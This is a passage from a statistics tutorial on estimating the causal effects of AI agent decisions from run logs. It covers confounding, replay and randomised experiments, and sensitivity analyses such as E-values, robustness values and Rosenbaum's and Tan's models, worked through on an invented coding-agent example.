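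For each task, Lee lists the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's *adherence* is the number of listed tools it used, divided by the number of tools that are on the list, in the run or both. A run that used four of five listed tools and one other would score 4/6, or 0.67. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task (95 per cent confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077).

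Lee interprets this gap as causal because the model and task are the same and only random sampling differs between runs. That rules out task difficulty and the model's general ability as explanations. But the sampling randomises only the seed, and an agent's choice of tools also depends on what happens after the run starts. If an agent misreads a file early on, it may both choose unusual tools and fail, even if the unusual tools did no harm. A slow website or an unexpected error could have the same effect.

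*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example that shows how large this problem can be. All tasks are identical, a fair coin toss decides whether each run succeeds, and a skill (a stored set of instructions) has no effect. The agent retrieves the skill exactly when its coin shows success. Suppose an analyst pairs each run that retrieved the skill with a separate run of the same task with the skill removed. The success rates are 100 and 50 per cent, so the skill appears to add 50 percentage points even though the pairs are perfectly matched on task.

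Halfway through the runs in Lee's data, the gap was 0.012 and not statistically significant. It was 0.015 at three-quarters and 0.039 at the end. Lee takes this as evidence of gradual drift and against a single early mistake. But runs that get into trouble may try other tools or end before reaching the later tools on the list, and either would also produce a late gap. Lee also found that one unusual tool call raises the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points, but an obstacle that lasts several steps could explain this.

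Selecting units by outcome creates a separate problem. Suppose that the coding agent attempted each bug once with a test and once without, and an analyst kept only the bugs with one pass and one failure. These would be 26 per cent of easy bugs and 46 per cent of hard ones, or 36 per cent overall. The run with the test would be the one that passed for 64 per cent of the bugs kept. The test would therefore appear to raise the pass rate by 28 points, from 36 to 64 per cent, when the true effect is 10 points. In this example, the selection nearly triples a real effect, though it wouldn't create one if there were none. Selecting bugs by whether the agent made both choices, as in the comparison of repeated runs above, doesn't have this problem.

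This matters for Lee's proposal to monitor runs and restart those with low adherence. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. The estimate covers only tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, and it assumes that restarted runs would reach the adherence of successful ones. In 65 per cent of all combinations, the model failed all three times, and a monitor couldn't identify those tasks in advance. The proposed monitor also acts when a run is 75 per cent complete, but nobody can tell when that is while the run is in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that checkpoints of this kind leak information about a run's final length. At a similar depth, one predictor scored 0.630 with such a checkpoint and 0.566 with one set at a fixed number of turns.

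There is good evidence that successful runs use more of the usual tools, but it is not yet known whether making an agent use them would help. Lee acknowledges that an unrecorded variable could affect both the use of these tools and success, and suggests splitting runs partway through and steering one branch back towards the usual tools.

### Replay from a saved state

In a replay experiment, researchers save a run just before a decision and continue it twice, once with the action and once without. Both branches share the same task, files and history, so a hidden variable in the saved state can't differ between them. If the average difference between branches disagrees with the effect estimated from the log, that estimate is probably confounded. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related method that treats a run as a structural causal model, resamples one step from the same policy and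 measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used replay to study *refreshing*, in which the harness checks the environment again and shows the agent the result. If agents refresh mainly when they are lost, refreshing will look harmful in an ordinary log, even if it isn't.

The researchers ran the model Qwen3-14B on household tasks in ALFWorld. A quarter of the way through each run, they either left the agent's latest observation alone or replaced it with an outdated one from two actions earlier. They then continued the run with and without a refresh. The results for an immediate refresh on 106 tasks were:

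| Observation | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Two actions out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

Both confidence intervals include zero. Among the 93 tasks that the agent solved in its unmodified run, refreshing on a correct observation lowered success by 6.45 percentage points (confidence interval 2.15 to 11.83). But refreshing could not have raised the success rate in that group, because it was already 100%.

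Xiao and colleagues then used the paired results to train a policy that decides when to refresh. They tested it on 75 new tasks under four conditions: a correct observation, a missing one, and observations one and two actions out of date. Across the 300 runs, success rose from 70.33 per cent with no refreshing to 73.33 per cent with the policy, with 11 rescues and 2 harms. The interval for the gain is 0.67 to 5.67 points.

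This 3-point gain is the effect of the policy, which refreshed in only 16.3 per cent of runs. The gain also depends on how often observations are wrong. The policy never refreshed when the observation was correct, and it gained 9.33 points when the observation was two actions out of date. If 5 per cent of real runs had such an error and the rest had none, the expected gain would be about half a point. The policy did slightly better than two simpler policies that refreshed whenever something looked wrong, but both differences could be due to chance.

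Replay can also help explain why an action works. In a further experiment, the harness observed the environment again but hid the result from the agent. This achieved eight of the ten rescues that a full refresh did, so most of the benefit didn't require the new information. An analyst could hardly have learned this from a log in which the agent saw the result of every observation.

### What replay cannot hold fixed

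Saving the files and the conversation isn't always enough to reproduce a run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times with the same random seed and continued it with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

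The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original. Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed the problem, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing the copies with an unmodified original run. None of the mismatches changed the final grade, and the experiment doesn't show how a language model would respond to them.

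The model may not repeat its choices either. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, restarted coding runs by repeating every recorded command up to a chosen step, then let the same model continue. The repeated commands returned the same codes 99.99 per cent of the time, and the model always took its most probable next token, so the continuations should in principle have matched the original runs. With one model and its serving software, 90 to 96 per cent of the continuations differed from the original. With another, about half differed. No outcome changed in 359 of these unmodified continuations, but the agents solved at most 3 per cent of tasks, so few successes could have become failures.

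An unmodified continuation provides a baseline for how much runs differ by chance. Without one, it is easy to mistake chance differences for the action rescuing or harming individual runs. Zhang points out that if both branches succeed independently half of the time, 25 per cent of pairs will show a success turning into a failure even though the action has no effect. The average difference between branches is still a valid estimate of the action's effect, and averaging several continuations makes it more precise. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports that when replayed runs provided the training signal for a coding agent, randomly altering 10 per cent of the replayed steps lowered the agent's success rate from 36.2 to 34.8 per cent. Using two replays instead of one recovered part of the loss.

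After a different action is inserted, the rest of the run also has to be executed live. Assuming that the remaining recorded steps would have followed takes less computation, but it can be badly wrong. When Gonuguntla switched to a larger model early in a run, only 3 per cent of the recorded steps after the switch matched what happened. Predictions from separate logs were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success.

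A snapshot cannot capture some things, such as how a human user will react or the state of an outside website. Replay also requires a way to make the agent take an action it may not have chosen. If the coding agent has just written that a test is unnecessary and the harness then inserts one, the agent's history contradicts itself. The agent may then use the test less than if it had chosen to write one.

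### Randomising some of the actions

If a coin flip decides whether the agent writes a test, difficulty can't influence the choice. Neither can any other hidden variable, including one that nobody has thought of and one that no snapshot could restore. Suppose that the team adds 200 runs to the coding log and assigns 100 to each action. The expected pass rates are 65 and 55 per cent. The standard error of the difference is

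√(0.65 × 0.35/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.07.

If the experiment gives exactly the expected difference of +0.10, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.24. The log's estimate of −0.20 is more than four standard errors below +0.10, so 200 runs are enough to reject it, but the interval includes zero, so they are not enough to establish that the test helps. The team would need about 750 randomised runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

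The log's estimate is easier to reject here only because the bias is large. If hidden confounding had shifted the estimate by 5 points instead of 30, a comparison with 200 randomised runs would detect it about one time in nine. The difference between the logged and randomised estimates can also help in choosing how much hidden confounding to allow for in a sensitivity analysis.

A disagreement between the experimental and logged estimates shows hidden confounding only if the experiment and the log are otherwise comparable. They should cover the same kinds of task, the same model version and the same period. If the team randomised test-writing only on small bugs, for safety, and tests help more on large ones, the two estimates would differ even without confounding. The action should also be the same, which can be hard to arrange if the agent writes better tests when it chooses to write them.

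When a run contains many decisions, the experiment also has to match the effect the team wants to estimate. Randomising one decision and letting the agent continue as usual gives the effect of that decision under the agent's usual later behaviour. Zhang notes that this is the wrong estimate if the team plans to change the later behaviour too. The team would then need to randomise the later decisions as well, or assign whole runs to the old or new policy.

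### What a passed test licenses

Suppose another log gives an estimated effect of +0.05, and 200 randomised runs give the same figure. The log passes the test, but the test's margin of error is about 0.14, so the log's estimate could still be wrong by that much. The team can rule out a bias as large as the one in the coding log, but it can't yet conclude that the action helps.

It is more useful to decide beforehand how much bias would be tolerable, then run enough trials to rule out anything larger. To rule out a bias of more than 5 points in either direction, the team would need about 1,700 randomised runs, even if the two estimates agreed exactly. By then the experiment alone would estimate the average effect almost as precisely, so the log would add little. The log would still be useful for questions the experiment is too small to answer, such as the effect in each programming language.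 But agreement on the average doesn't guarantee that the log is accurate within each language, because a bias of −10 points in one and +10 in another could cancel out.

Passing a test for confounding on one decision doesn't show that confounding will be negligible over a long run. In the example from Namkoong and colleagues where actions have no effect, setting Γ to 1.1 creates a false difference of about 2 points between the two actions at a single step, which an experiment with 200 runs would almost never detect. Over ten steps, the false difference between always choosing one action and always choosing the other would be 23 points.

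An estimate from the log can match a large experiment perfectly and still be wrong, because the log and the experiment usually measure the outcome in the same way. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a language model that grades answers and favours long ones. If an action makes answers longer without making them better, both the log and the experiment will show a benefit. Only a better measure of the outcome would reveal the mistake.

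## Sensitivity analysis for a single decision

A team can't always run new experiments, and a log that passes a test for confounding may still contain some. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how much confounding would overturn a conclusion. The analyst assumes a hidden confounder of a given strength, computes the most it could have changed the estimate, and raises the strength until the conclusion fails. The strength at which it fails is the *tipping point*.

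In the coding log, runs with a test passed 20 percentage points less often than runs without one, which suggests that writing a test first does harm. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn this conclusion. It can't show whether such a confounder exists, but people who know the agent can use the result to judge whether one that strong is plausible.

### Cornfield's argument about smoking

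By the 1950s, studies had found that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a person's genes might cause both the smoking and the cancer. In response, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues worked out in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) how strongly such a gene would have to be related to smoking to explain the difference.

Suppose that smoking has no effect. Let r₁ be the cancer rate among people with the gene and r₀ the rate among people without it. Let p₁ be the share of smokers with the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers with it. The ratio of the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers is then

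[r₁p₁ + r₀(1 − p₁)] / [r₁p₀ + r₀(1 − p₀)].

For given values of p₁ and p₀, this ratio is largest when only people with the gene get cancer, and it then equals p₁/p₀. The gene would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to produce a ninefold difference. For given cancer rates, the ratio is largest when every smoker has the gene and no non-smoker does, so the gene would also have to raise the cancer rate at least ninefold.

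According to Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, Cornfield and colleagues could point out that nobody had suggested a plausible factor of this kind. Such a factor was even harder to imagine for heavy smokers, for whom the ratio was about 60. Besides this calculation, their case drew on animal experiments and on the consistency of results across populations.

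The same reasoning gives much weaker support for a causal reading of the coding log. Runs without a test passed 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 times as often as runs with one. For bug difficulty to explain this gap without any effect from the test, easy bugs would have to be at least 1.4 times as common among the runs without a test and pass at least 1.4 times as often as hard bugs. They are four times as common there and pass more than twice as often.

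Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, derive similar conditions for differences. For a binary confounder to explain a gap of 0.20 on its own, its prevalence must differ by at least 0.20 between the two groups, and it must change the pass rate by at least 0.20. The larger of these two differences must also be at least √0.20, or about 0.45. In the coding log, the two differences are 0.60 and 0.50. Unlike the conditions on ratios, the conditions on differences become weaker when the confounder has more values. With three levels of difficulty, the thresholds fall to 0.10 and 0.32.

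### Bounds with no limit on confounding

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that assume nothing about hidden confounders. For the coding log, they give the range of −0.60 to +0.40 found earlier.

For any action and outcome with two values each, the ends of the range are

lowest effect = −P(A = 1, Y = 0) − P(A = 0, Y = 1)

highest effect = P(A = 1, Y = 1) + P(A = 0, Y = 0).

The lowest effect occurs if every run that failed with a test would have passed without one, and every run that passed without a test would have failed with one. The highest effect occurs if every run that passed with a test would have failed without one, and every run that failed without a test would have passed with one. The probabilities of the four combinations of test or no test and pass or fail add up to 1, so the range is always 1 wide. The lower end can't be above zero and the upper end can't be below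 it, so the range always includes zero.

Suppose the agent would fix 6,000 of the 10,000 bugs with or without a test and would never fix the other 4,000. If it wrote tests for 2,500 bugs of each kind, it would produce the same log, even though the tests had no effect on any run. An analyst can construct a no-effect explanation like this for any log with a two-valued action and outcome. To learn whether an action helps or harms, the analyst therefore has to assume some limit on the confounding.

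### The E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine Cornfield's two conditions into one formula. Let

- R_A be the largest ratio between the two groups in how common any one value of the confounder is;
- R_Y be the largest ratio between the outcome rates at two values of the confounder, when the action is the same.

Hidden confounding can then change the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

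B = R_A R_Y / (R_A + R_Y − 1).

The confounder can have any number of values or be a combination of several variables, and the action can work better for some values than for others. If either R_A or R_Y is extremely large, B is close to the other, which gives Cornfield's conditions again.

The *E-value* is the value that R_A and R_Y would both need to have for B to equal the observed risk ratio, RR. Setting them both to E gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and solving this equation gives the formula that VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose that researchers report:

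**E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).**

If the ratio is below 1, the analyst first inverts it. If the estimate is a difference, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the ratio of the two underlying rates. For the coding log, the ratio is 1.4 and the E-value is 1.4 + √0.56 = 2.15. A confounder could explain the whole apparent harm if both its ratios were 2.15, but not if both were lower. For comparison, the ninefold ratio for smoking has an E-value of 17.5.

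Bug difficulty is a strong enough confounder to reverse the direction of the log's estimate of 1.4. Easy bugs are four times as common among runs without a test, so R_A is 4. Without a test, the agent fixes 80 per cent of easy bugs and 30 per cent of hard ones, so R_Y is 2.67. B is then 1.88, and the true ratio could be as low as 1.4/1.88 = 0.74. The actual ratio is 0.55/0.65 = 0.85, which is above this limit but below 1.

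A confounder with one ratio below the E-value can still explain the apparent harm if the other ratio is large enough. For example, if R_A is 4, an R_Y of only 1.62 would suffice.

### Criticisms of the E-value

As critics point out, the E-value only transforms the observed risk ratio and contains no information about actual confounders, so no E-value is large or small in itself. For this reason, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) give no cut-offs in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*. They ask researchers to name the likely confounders and to compare the E-value with the associations of variables that they or others have measured. Without that comparison, an E-value of 2.15 adds little to the risk ratio of 1.4 from which it is calculated.

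A second objection is that many weak confounders can add up to a strong one. Suppose two independent confounders each have ratios of 1.5 with the action and the outcome. Each looks too weak to matter, but if their effects multiply, their combined ratios are 2.25, which is above the coding log's E-value. VanderWeele and Mathur accept this point and say that the data are probably unsuitable for the question if three or four important confounders are known to be missing. Someone auditing a coding agent could easily find that many.

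Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed how researchers use E-values and found that few papers concluded that confounding threatened their results. The E-values in those few papers were similar to the E-values in papers that reported no threat. The reviewers warn that because E-values are easy to calculate, they may make the poor handling of confounding worse. In reply, VanderWeele and Mathur point out that of the 69 comparison papers, which did not report E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They agree that researchers may report E-values mainly when the numbers are favourable, and want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis whatever the result. The review is good evidence that people misread E-values, but it gives no reason to leave out sensitivity analysis.

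The result also depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. Counting failures instead of passes in the coding log gives a ratio of 0.50/0.30 = 1.67 and an E-value of 2.72. This is as valid as counting passes, provided R_Y also describes failures. Putting an odds ratio into the formula is a worse mistake. The log's odds ratio of 2.33 would give an E-value of 4.1. The formula works with odds ratios only when the outcome is rare, and for most agents neither passes nor failures are rare enough. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, derives separate bounds for odds ratios because converting them to risk ratios can cause problems.

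The E-value formula describes the worst case. VanderWeele and Ding note that a confounder that reaches the E-value could explain the estimate but doesn't have to, and that a rare one would cause less bias. A low E-value therefore means that the evidence for an effect is weak, not that the action has no effect.

### Explained variance and the robustness value

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a method in 2020 for analysts who use linear regression. It measures a confounder by how much variance it explains:

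- R²_A is the share of the variance in the action that the confounder explains;
- R²_Y is the share of the outcome's remaining variance that it explains, once the action is accounted for.

If the log contains other recorded variables, both shares refer to the variance that those variables leave unexplained. The size of the bias is

|bias| = √[R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A)] × s_Y / s_A,

where s_A is the standard deviation of the action, and s_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome that remains after accounting for the action. For the coding log:

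1. Half the runs have a test, so the variance of the action is 0.25 and s_A is 0.5.
2. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 among runs with a test and 0.21 among runs without one. The average is 0.23, so s_Y is 0.48.
3. The correlation between difficulty and the action is 0.6, so R²_A is 0.36.
4. Among runs with the same action, difficulty has a variance of 0.16. A hard bug lowers the pass rate by 0.5, so difficulty accounts for 0.5² × 0.16 = 0.04 of the outcome's variance, and R²_Y is 0.04/0.23 = 0.17.
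5. The bias is √(0.174 × 0.36/0.64) × 0.48/0.5 = 0.30.

This is the same 30 points as before.

The *robustness value* is the share of both variances that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. Let f be the size of the estimate multiplied by s_A/s_Y, which is 0.21 for the coding log. Then

**robustness value = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]**,

or about 19 per cent. A confounder that explained less than 19 per cent of both variances could not produce the whole apparent harm.

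Difficulty explains 36 per cent of the action, which is above the robustness value of 19 per cent, but only 17 per cent of the remaining outcome variance, which is just below it. The conclusion still fails, because a confounder that explains 36 per cent of the action can overturn it by explaining anything above 8 per cent of the remaining outcome variance. A confounder that explained all of that variance would need to explain only 4 per cent of the action. It would therefore be a mistake to reject a confounder because one of its shares is below 19 per cent.

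### The marginal sensitivity model

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced the *marginal sensitivity model* in 2006. It limits how much the hidden confounder can influence the action and sets no limit on how much it can influence the outcome. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, state it as follows. Let e(x) be the probability of the action given the recorded variables, and e₀(x, u) the probability given the hidden confounder as well. Then

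1/Λ ≤ [e₀(x, u) / (1 − e₀(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

Knowing the confounder can change the odds of the action by a factor of at most Λ. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the coding log, the agent wrote a test in half of all runs, so the overall odds of writing a test are 1. The odds are 4 for a hard bug and 1/4 for an easy one, so Λ is 4.

An analyst who assumes that Λ is at most 4 can find the range of possible effects in five steps:

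1. By Bayes' rule, the limit on the odds is also a limit on the mix of bugs. No kind of bug can be more than four times as common in one group as in the other.
2. Let q₁ be the share of the runs without a test that would have passed with one. Of the runs that did have a test, half passed. The two groups contain the same kinds of bug in different proportions, so neither passes nor failures can be more than four times as common, or less than a quarter as common, in one group as in the other.
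3. The failure rate in the unobserved case is therefore at least 0.5/4 = 0.125, so q₁ is at most 0.875. The pass rate is at least 0.5/4, so q₁ is at least 0.125. Averaging with the observed half of the runs gives a pass rate for do(A = 1) between 0.31 and 0.69.
4. The same reasoning applies to the runs with a test, if the agent had skipped it. The observed pass rate without a test is 0.70, so theirs would have been between 0.70/4 = 0.175 and 1 − 0.30/4 = 0.925. The pass rate for do(A = 0) is between 0.44 and 0.81.
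5. The lowest possible effect is 0.3125 − 0.8125 = −0.50, and the highest is 0.6875 − 0.4375 = +0.25.

Step 5 assumes that one confounder could produce both extremes at once. Dorn and Guo prove that this is always possible in the marginal sensitivity model.

For smaller values of Λ, a different limit can apply in steps 3 and 4. With a pass rate of p in the observed group, the unobserved rate must be between the larger of p/Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − p), and the smaller of Λp and 1 − (1 − p)/Λ. These are the results for the coding log:

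| Λ | Possible effect of writing a test first |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 |
| 5/3 | −0.36 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.40 to +0.08 |
| 4 | −0.50 to +0.25 |
| No limit | −0.60 to +0.40 |

For values of Λ up to 7/3, the upper end is 0.15Λ − 0.10 − 0.25/Λ. It reaches zero at **Λ = 5/3**, the tipping point. At that value, the agent's probability of writing a test would range only from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent, depending on the bug.

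This result comes from the confounder in the no-effect explanation above, in which the agent would fix 6,000 bugs whether or not it wrote a test and would never fix the other 4,000. It wrote a test for 42 per cent of the bugs it would fix and 62.5 per cent of those it wouldn't, so the odds of writing a test were 5/7 and 5/3. This confounder completely determines the outcome. A more realistic one would usually need a stronger influence on the action to produce the same result.

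The tipping point also depends on what the team wants to know. If writing a test is worth the time only if it adds at least 5 percentage points, the tipping point is the Λ at which the upper end reaches +0.05, which is 1.88.

If Λ is too low, the range can exclude the true effect. The true effect of +0.10 is inside the range for Λ = 4 but outside the range for Λ = 2. A plausible value of Λ has to come from evidence outside the calculation.

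### Rosenbaum's Γ

Paul Rosenbaum's older model instead limits Γ, the largest ratio between the odds of the action at any two values of the confounder. In the coding log, Γ is 16, while Λ is 4 because it compares the odds for each kind of bug with the odds for all bugs combined.

Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, show how the two scales are related. If the odds never differ from the overall odds by more than a factor of Λ, the odds at two values of the confounder can't differ by more than a factor of Λ². For any confounder consistent with the data, Λ also can't exceed Γ, so Γ is between Λ and Λ².

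Λ depends on how common each value of the confounder is, so there is no fixed conversion between Λ and Γ. Suppose that only 1 per cent of bugs were hard and the agent treated each kind of bug as before. It would write a test for 20.6 per cent of all bugs, so the overall odds would be 0.26. Hard bugs would still have odds of 4, so Λ would be 15.4, almost four times its earlier value, while Γ would still be 16.

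Confusing Λ with Γ can lead to errors in either direction. An analyst who entered 16 as Λ for the coding log would get a range of −0.58 to +0.36, which is nearly as wide as with no limit. An analyst who entered 4 as Γ would assume that difficulty influences the agent much less than it does. The tipping points also differ. In the no-effect explanation of the log, the odds are 5/7 and 5/3, so the same confounder has Λ = 5/3 and Γ = 7/3.

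Rosenbaum's method usually applies to matched pairs, such as two runs with the same recorded variables, one with a test and one without. For each Γ, the analyst computes the largest p-value that hidden confounding could produce for the hypothesis that the action has no effect on any unit. Zhao and colleagues note that turning this result into a confidence interval for the average effect usually requires assuming that the effect is the same for every unit. The marginal sensitivity model doesn't require that assumption.

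### Sharp and loose bounds

Some methods give a wider range than their assumptions require. A range is *sharp* if it contains every effect consistent with the data and the stated limit, and no others. The ranges in the table above are sharp. A popular method by Zhao and colleagues gives wider ones.

Their method uses reweighting, with a weight of 1 divided by the probability of a test for each run that had one. With Λ = 4, the probability in the coding log could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so the weight could be anywhere from 1.25 to 5. To find the highest possible pass rate with a test, the method of Zhao and colleagues gives every passing run a weight of 5 and every failing run a weight of 1.25. The weighted pass rate is

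(0.5 × 5) / (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.25) = 0.80.

These weights contradict the log. Half of all runs had a test, so the correct weights must average 2 over the runs with a test, and these average 3.125. Dorn and Guo add this requirement, which they call a *balancing constraint*. Only 20 per cent of the runs with a test can then have a weight of 5, and the other 80 per cent must have a weight of 1.25, since 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. All the heavily weighted runs can be passing runs, but the remaining passing runs, which are 30 per cent of the group, get the lower weight. The highest possible pass rate is

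(0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 1.25) / 2 = 0.69.

This agrees with step 3 of the earlier calculation. The loose figure of 0.80 is higher than 0.75, the most that the data allow with no limit on confounding. The loose range for the effect, −0.70 to +0.43, is also wider than the range with no limit on confounding.

Loose bounds are still valid, because they contain the sharp ones, but they make a conclusion look more fragile than it is. For the coding log, the tipping point is 1.53 with loose bounds and 1.67 with sharp ones. Dorn and Guo warn that if a small Λ brings zero into the range, an analyst can't attribute this to confounding unless the bounds are sharp.

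When a log has recorded variables, the weights must balance at every value of those variables, which can mean infinitely many constraints. Dorn and Guo prove that one constraint is enough to get sharp bounds on a pass rate. That constraint uses the Λ/(Λ + 1) quantile of the outcome at each value of the recorded variables. For Λ = 4 this is the 80th percentile, which is why the top 20 per cent of runs got the high weight.

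They show how much this can matter with an invented example in which a recorded variable predicts the outcome but is unrelated to the treatment. At Λ = 2, the average outcome under treatment is between −0.27 and +0.27, however much the recorded variable varies. But the loose range keeps widening as the variable becomes more spread out, and extends to at least ±0.86 when the standard deviation is 3.

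Sharp bounds can therefore be narrower when the analyst has recorded good predictors of the outcome. Suppose the coding log contained a two-valued variable unrelated to whether the agent wrote a test, and that among runs with a test, 90 per cent passed at one value and 10 per cent at the other. If both values were equally common, the highest possible pass rate with a test at Λ = 4 would fall from 0.69 to 0.59. A variable that perfectly predicted the outcome of each action would remove the uncertainty entirely, because there would be no remaining variation in the outcome for a hidden confounder to explain.

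### Sampling error

All these calculations treat the observed rates as exact. A log has a limited number of runs, so an analyst should find the tipping point for both the estimate and the end of its confidence interval nearest zero. The table gives both tipping points for the coding log and for an invented log of 200 runs with the same pass rates.

| Measure | Estimate alone | 95% limit, 10,000 runs | 95% limit, 200 runs |
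|---|---|---|---|
| E-value | 2.15 | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| Robustness value | 19% | 17% | 7% |
| Tipping point for Λ | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.18 |

Sampling error makes little difference with 10,000 runs, but with 200, much weaker confounding would be enough to remove the evidence of harm. The same thing happens in medicine, as in *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, a review of studies of a class of diabetes drugs. Its E-value is 1.63 for the main estimate but only about 1.16 for the confidence limit. VanderWeele and Mathur report that 33 of the 87 papers in the review by Blum, Tan and Ioannidis gave an E-value only for the estimate.

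Zhao and colleagues use the *percentile bootstrap* for the marginal sensitivity model. The analyst draws many new samples from the log, with replacement, and computes lower and upper bounds on the effect from each one. A 95 per cent interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower bounds to the 97.5th percentile of the upper bounds. When the log is large, this interval contains the whole range of possible effects at least 95 per cent of the time.

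Sensitivity intervals are less reliable when samples are small. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues with 200 observations, the intervals were too narrow when some units had very little chance of being observed. Dorn and Guo simulated 500 observations and found that one version of their method, with a nominal coverage of 90 per cent, contained the true range 85 per cent of the time, while the looser method of Zhao and colleagues always contained it. A team with a small log might therefore prefer the looser bounds, or at least compute both.

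### Recent estimators

Agent logs often contain many recorded variables, and newer methods use machine learning to adjust for them. Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, describe an omitted-variable method that does not require a linear model. Their example comes from the travel company Booking.com, which wanted to know whether buying an extra product, such as a taxi transfer, leads customers to make more bookings. Loyal customers may do both, and the company could not make customers buy the extra product in an experiment. The published analysis uses simulated data.

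For the effect on the units that received the treatment, their formula is

bias² = ρ² × C²_Y × C²_D × S².

C²_Y is the same share of outcome variance as R²_Y. C²_D is the proportional increase in the average odds of treatment when the confounder is known. S² is a scale factor that the analyst computes from the data. ρ² measures how closely the confounder's errors in predicting the outcome match its errors in predicting the treatment.

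In the coding log, C²_Y is 0.174 and S² is 0.92. The odds of a test are 1 when the difficulty is unknown and average (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125 when it is known, so C²_D is 1.125. Bach and colleagues say analysts typically set ρ² to its maximum of 1, which here gives an upper limit of 0.42 on the bias. The true value of ρ² is 0.5, which gives the actual bias of 0.30.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the sharp bounds of the marginal sensitivity model with a *doubly robust* estimator, which uses models of both the treatment and the outcome so that moderate errors in either do less harm. The estimator can use flexible machine-learning models that learn too slowly for some earlier methods. Jin and colleagues use it to choose who should receive a treatment, and argue that an earlier method's loose bounds made its recommendations too cautious. In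 data from a job-training programme, a method that ignored hidden confounding recommended training for almost everyone. As Jin and colleagues allowed for more confounding, their method recommended training for a narrower group, with more education but lower previous earnings.

Machine learning helps these methods make better use of the recorded variables, but it can't estimate the strength of a confounder that isn't in the log, so the analyst still has to judge that.

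### What the analyst has to judge

| Method | Result for the coding log | What the analyst must judge | Value for bug difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on confounding | −0.60 to +0.40 | Nothing | – |
| E-value | 2.15 | Ratios linking the confounder to the action and the outcome | 4 and 2.67 |
| Robustness value | 19% | Shares of variance explained in the action and the outcome | 36% and 17% |
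| Marginal sensitivity model | Λ = 5/3 | Largest change in the odds of the action | 4 |

The three tipping points are on different scales, so comparing 2.15 with 5/3 doesn't show that the result is more robust under one method than another.

The marginal sensitivity model suits agent logs when the team knows more about the agent's choices than about what makes tasks succeed. A developer may be able to bound how much the agent's probability of writing a test varies between bugs that look the same in the log. The model requires no other judgement, but the range it produces can be much wider than necessary because the model allows the confounder to determine the outcome completely.

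The E-value and the robustness value can use knowledge about the outcome as well. If repeated runs show that task difficulty explains only a small share of the remaining variation in success, difficulty can cause only limited bias, even if the agent responds to it strongly. Using this knowledge requires a second judgement, and the analyst may overlook other confounders. The robustness value is convenient when the analyst already has a regression. The E-value needs only two rates, so it is the easiest to calculate for someone else's published result.

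All three calculations cover a single decision, so they don't capture how bias compounds over a run.

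## Sensitivity analysis for a sequence of decisions

When a new policy changes many of an agent's decisions, hidden confounding can distort the estimate at every step, and the distortions multiply. To get a useful range of possible effects, an analyst usually has to assume limits on where the confounding occurs or how long it lasts, as well as on how strong it is.

### Where sequential ignorability enters

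In off-policy evaluation by reweighting, let π be the behaviour policy and π̄ the new policy. The weight for step t is

ρₜ = π̄(Aₜ | Hₜ) / π(Aₜ | Hₜ),

where Hₜ is the recorded history. The *importance-sampling formula* is then

average outcome under π̄ = E[Y × ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T].

Suppose the coding agent makes three edits in a run and decides after each one whether to run the tests, which it does half the time. If the new policy always runs them, a logged run with tests after every edit has weight 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and every other run has weight 0.

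The agent may also have used unrecorded information, Uₜ. The correct denominator is then π(Aₜ | Hₜ, Uₜ), which the analyst doesn't know. Sequential ignorability is what allows the analyst to leave Uₜ out. If it fails, the correct weight for a run is the analyst's weight multiplied by an unknown factor at every step:
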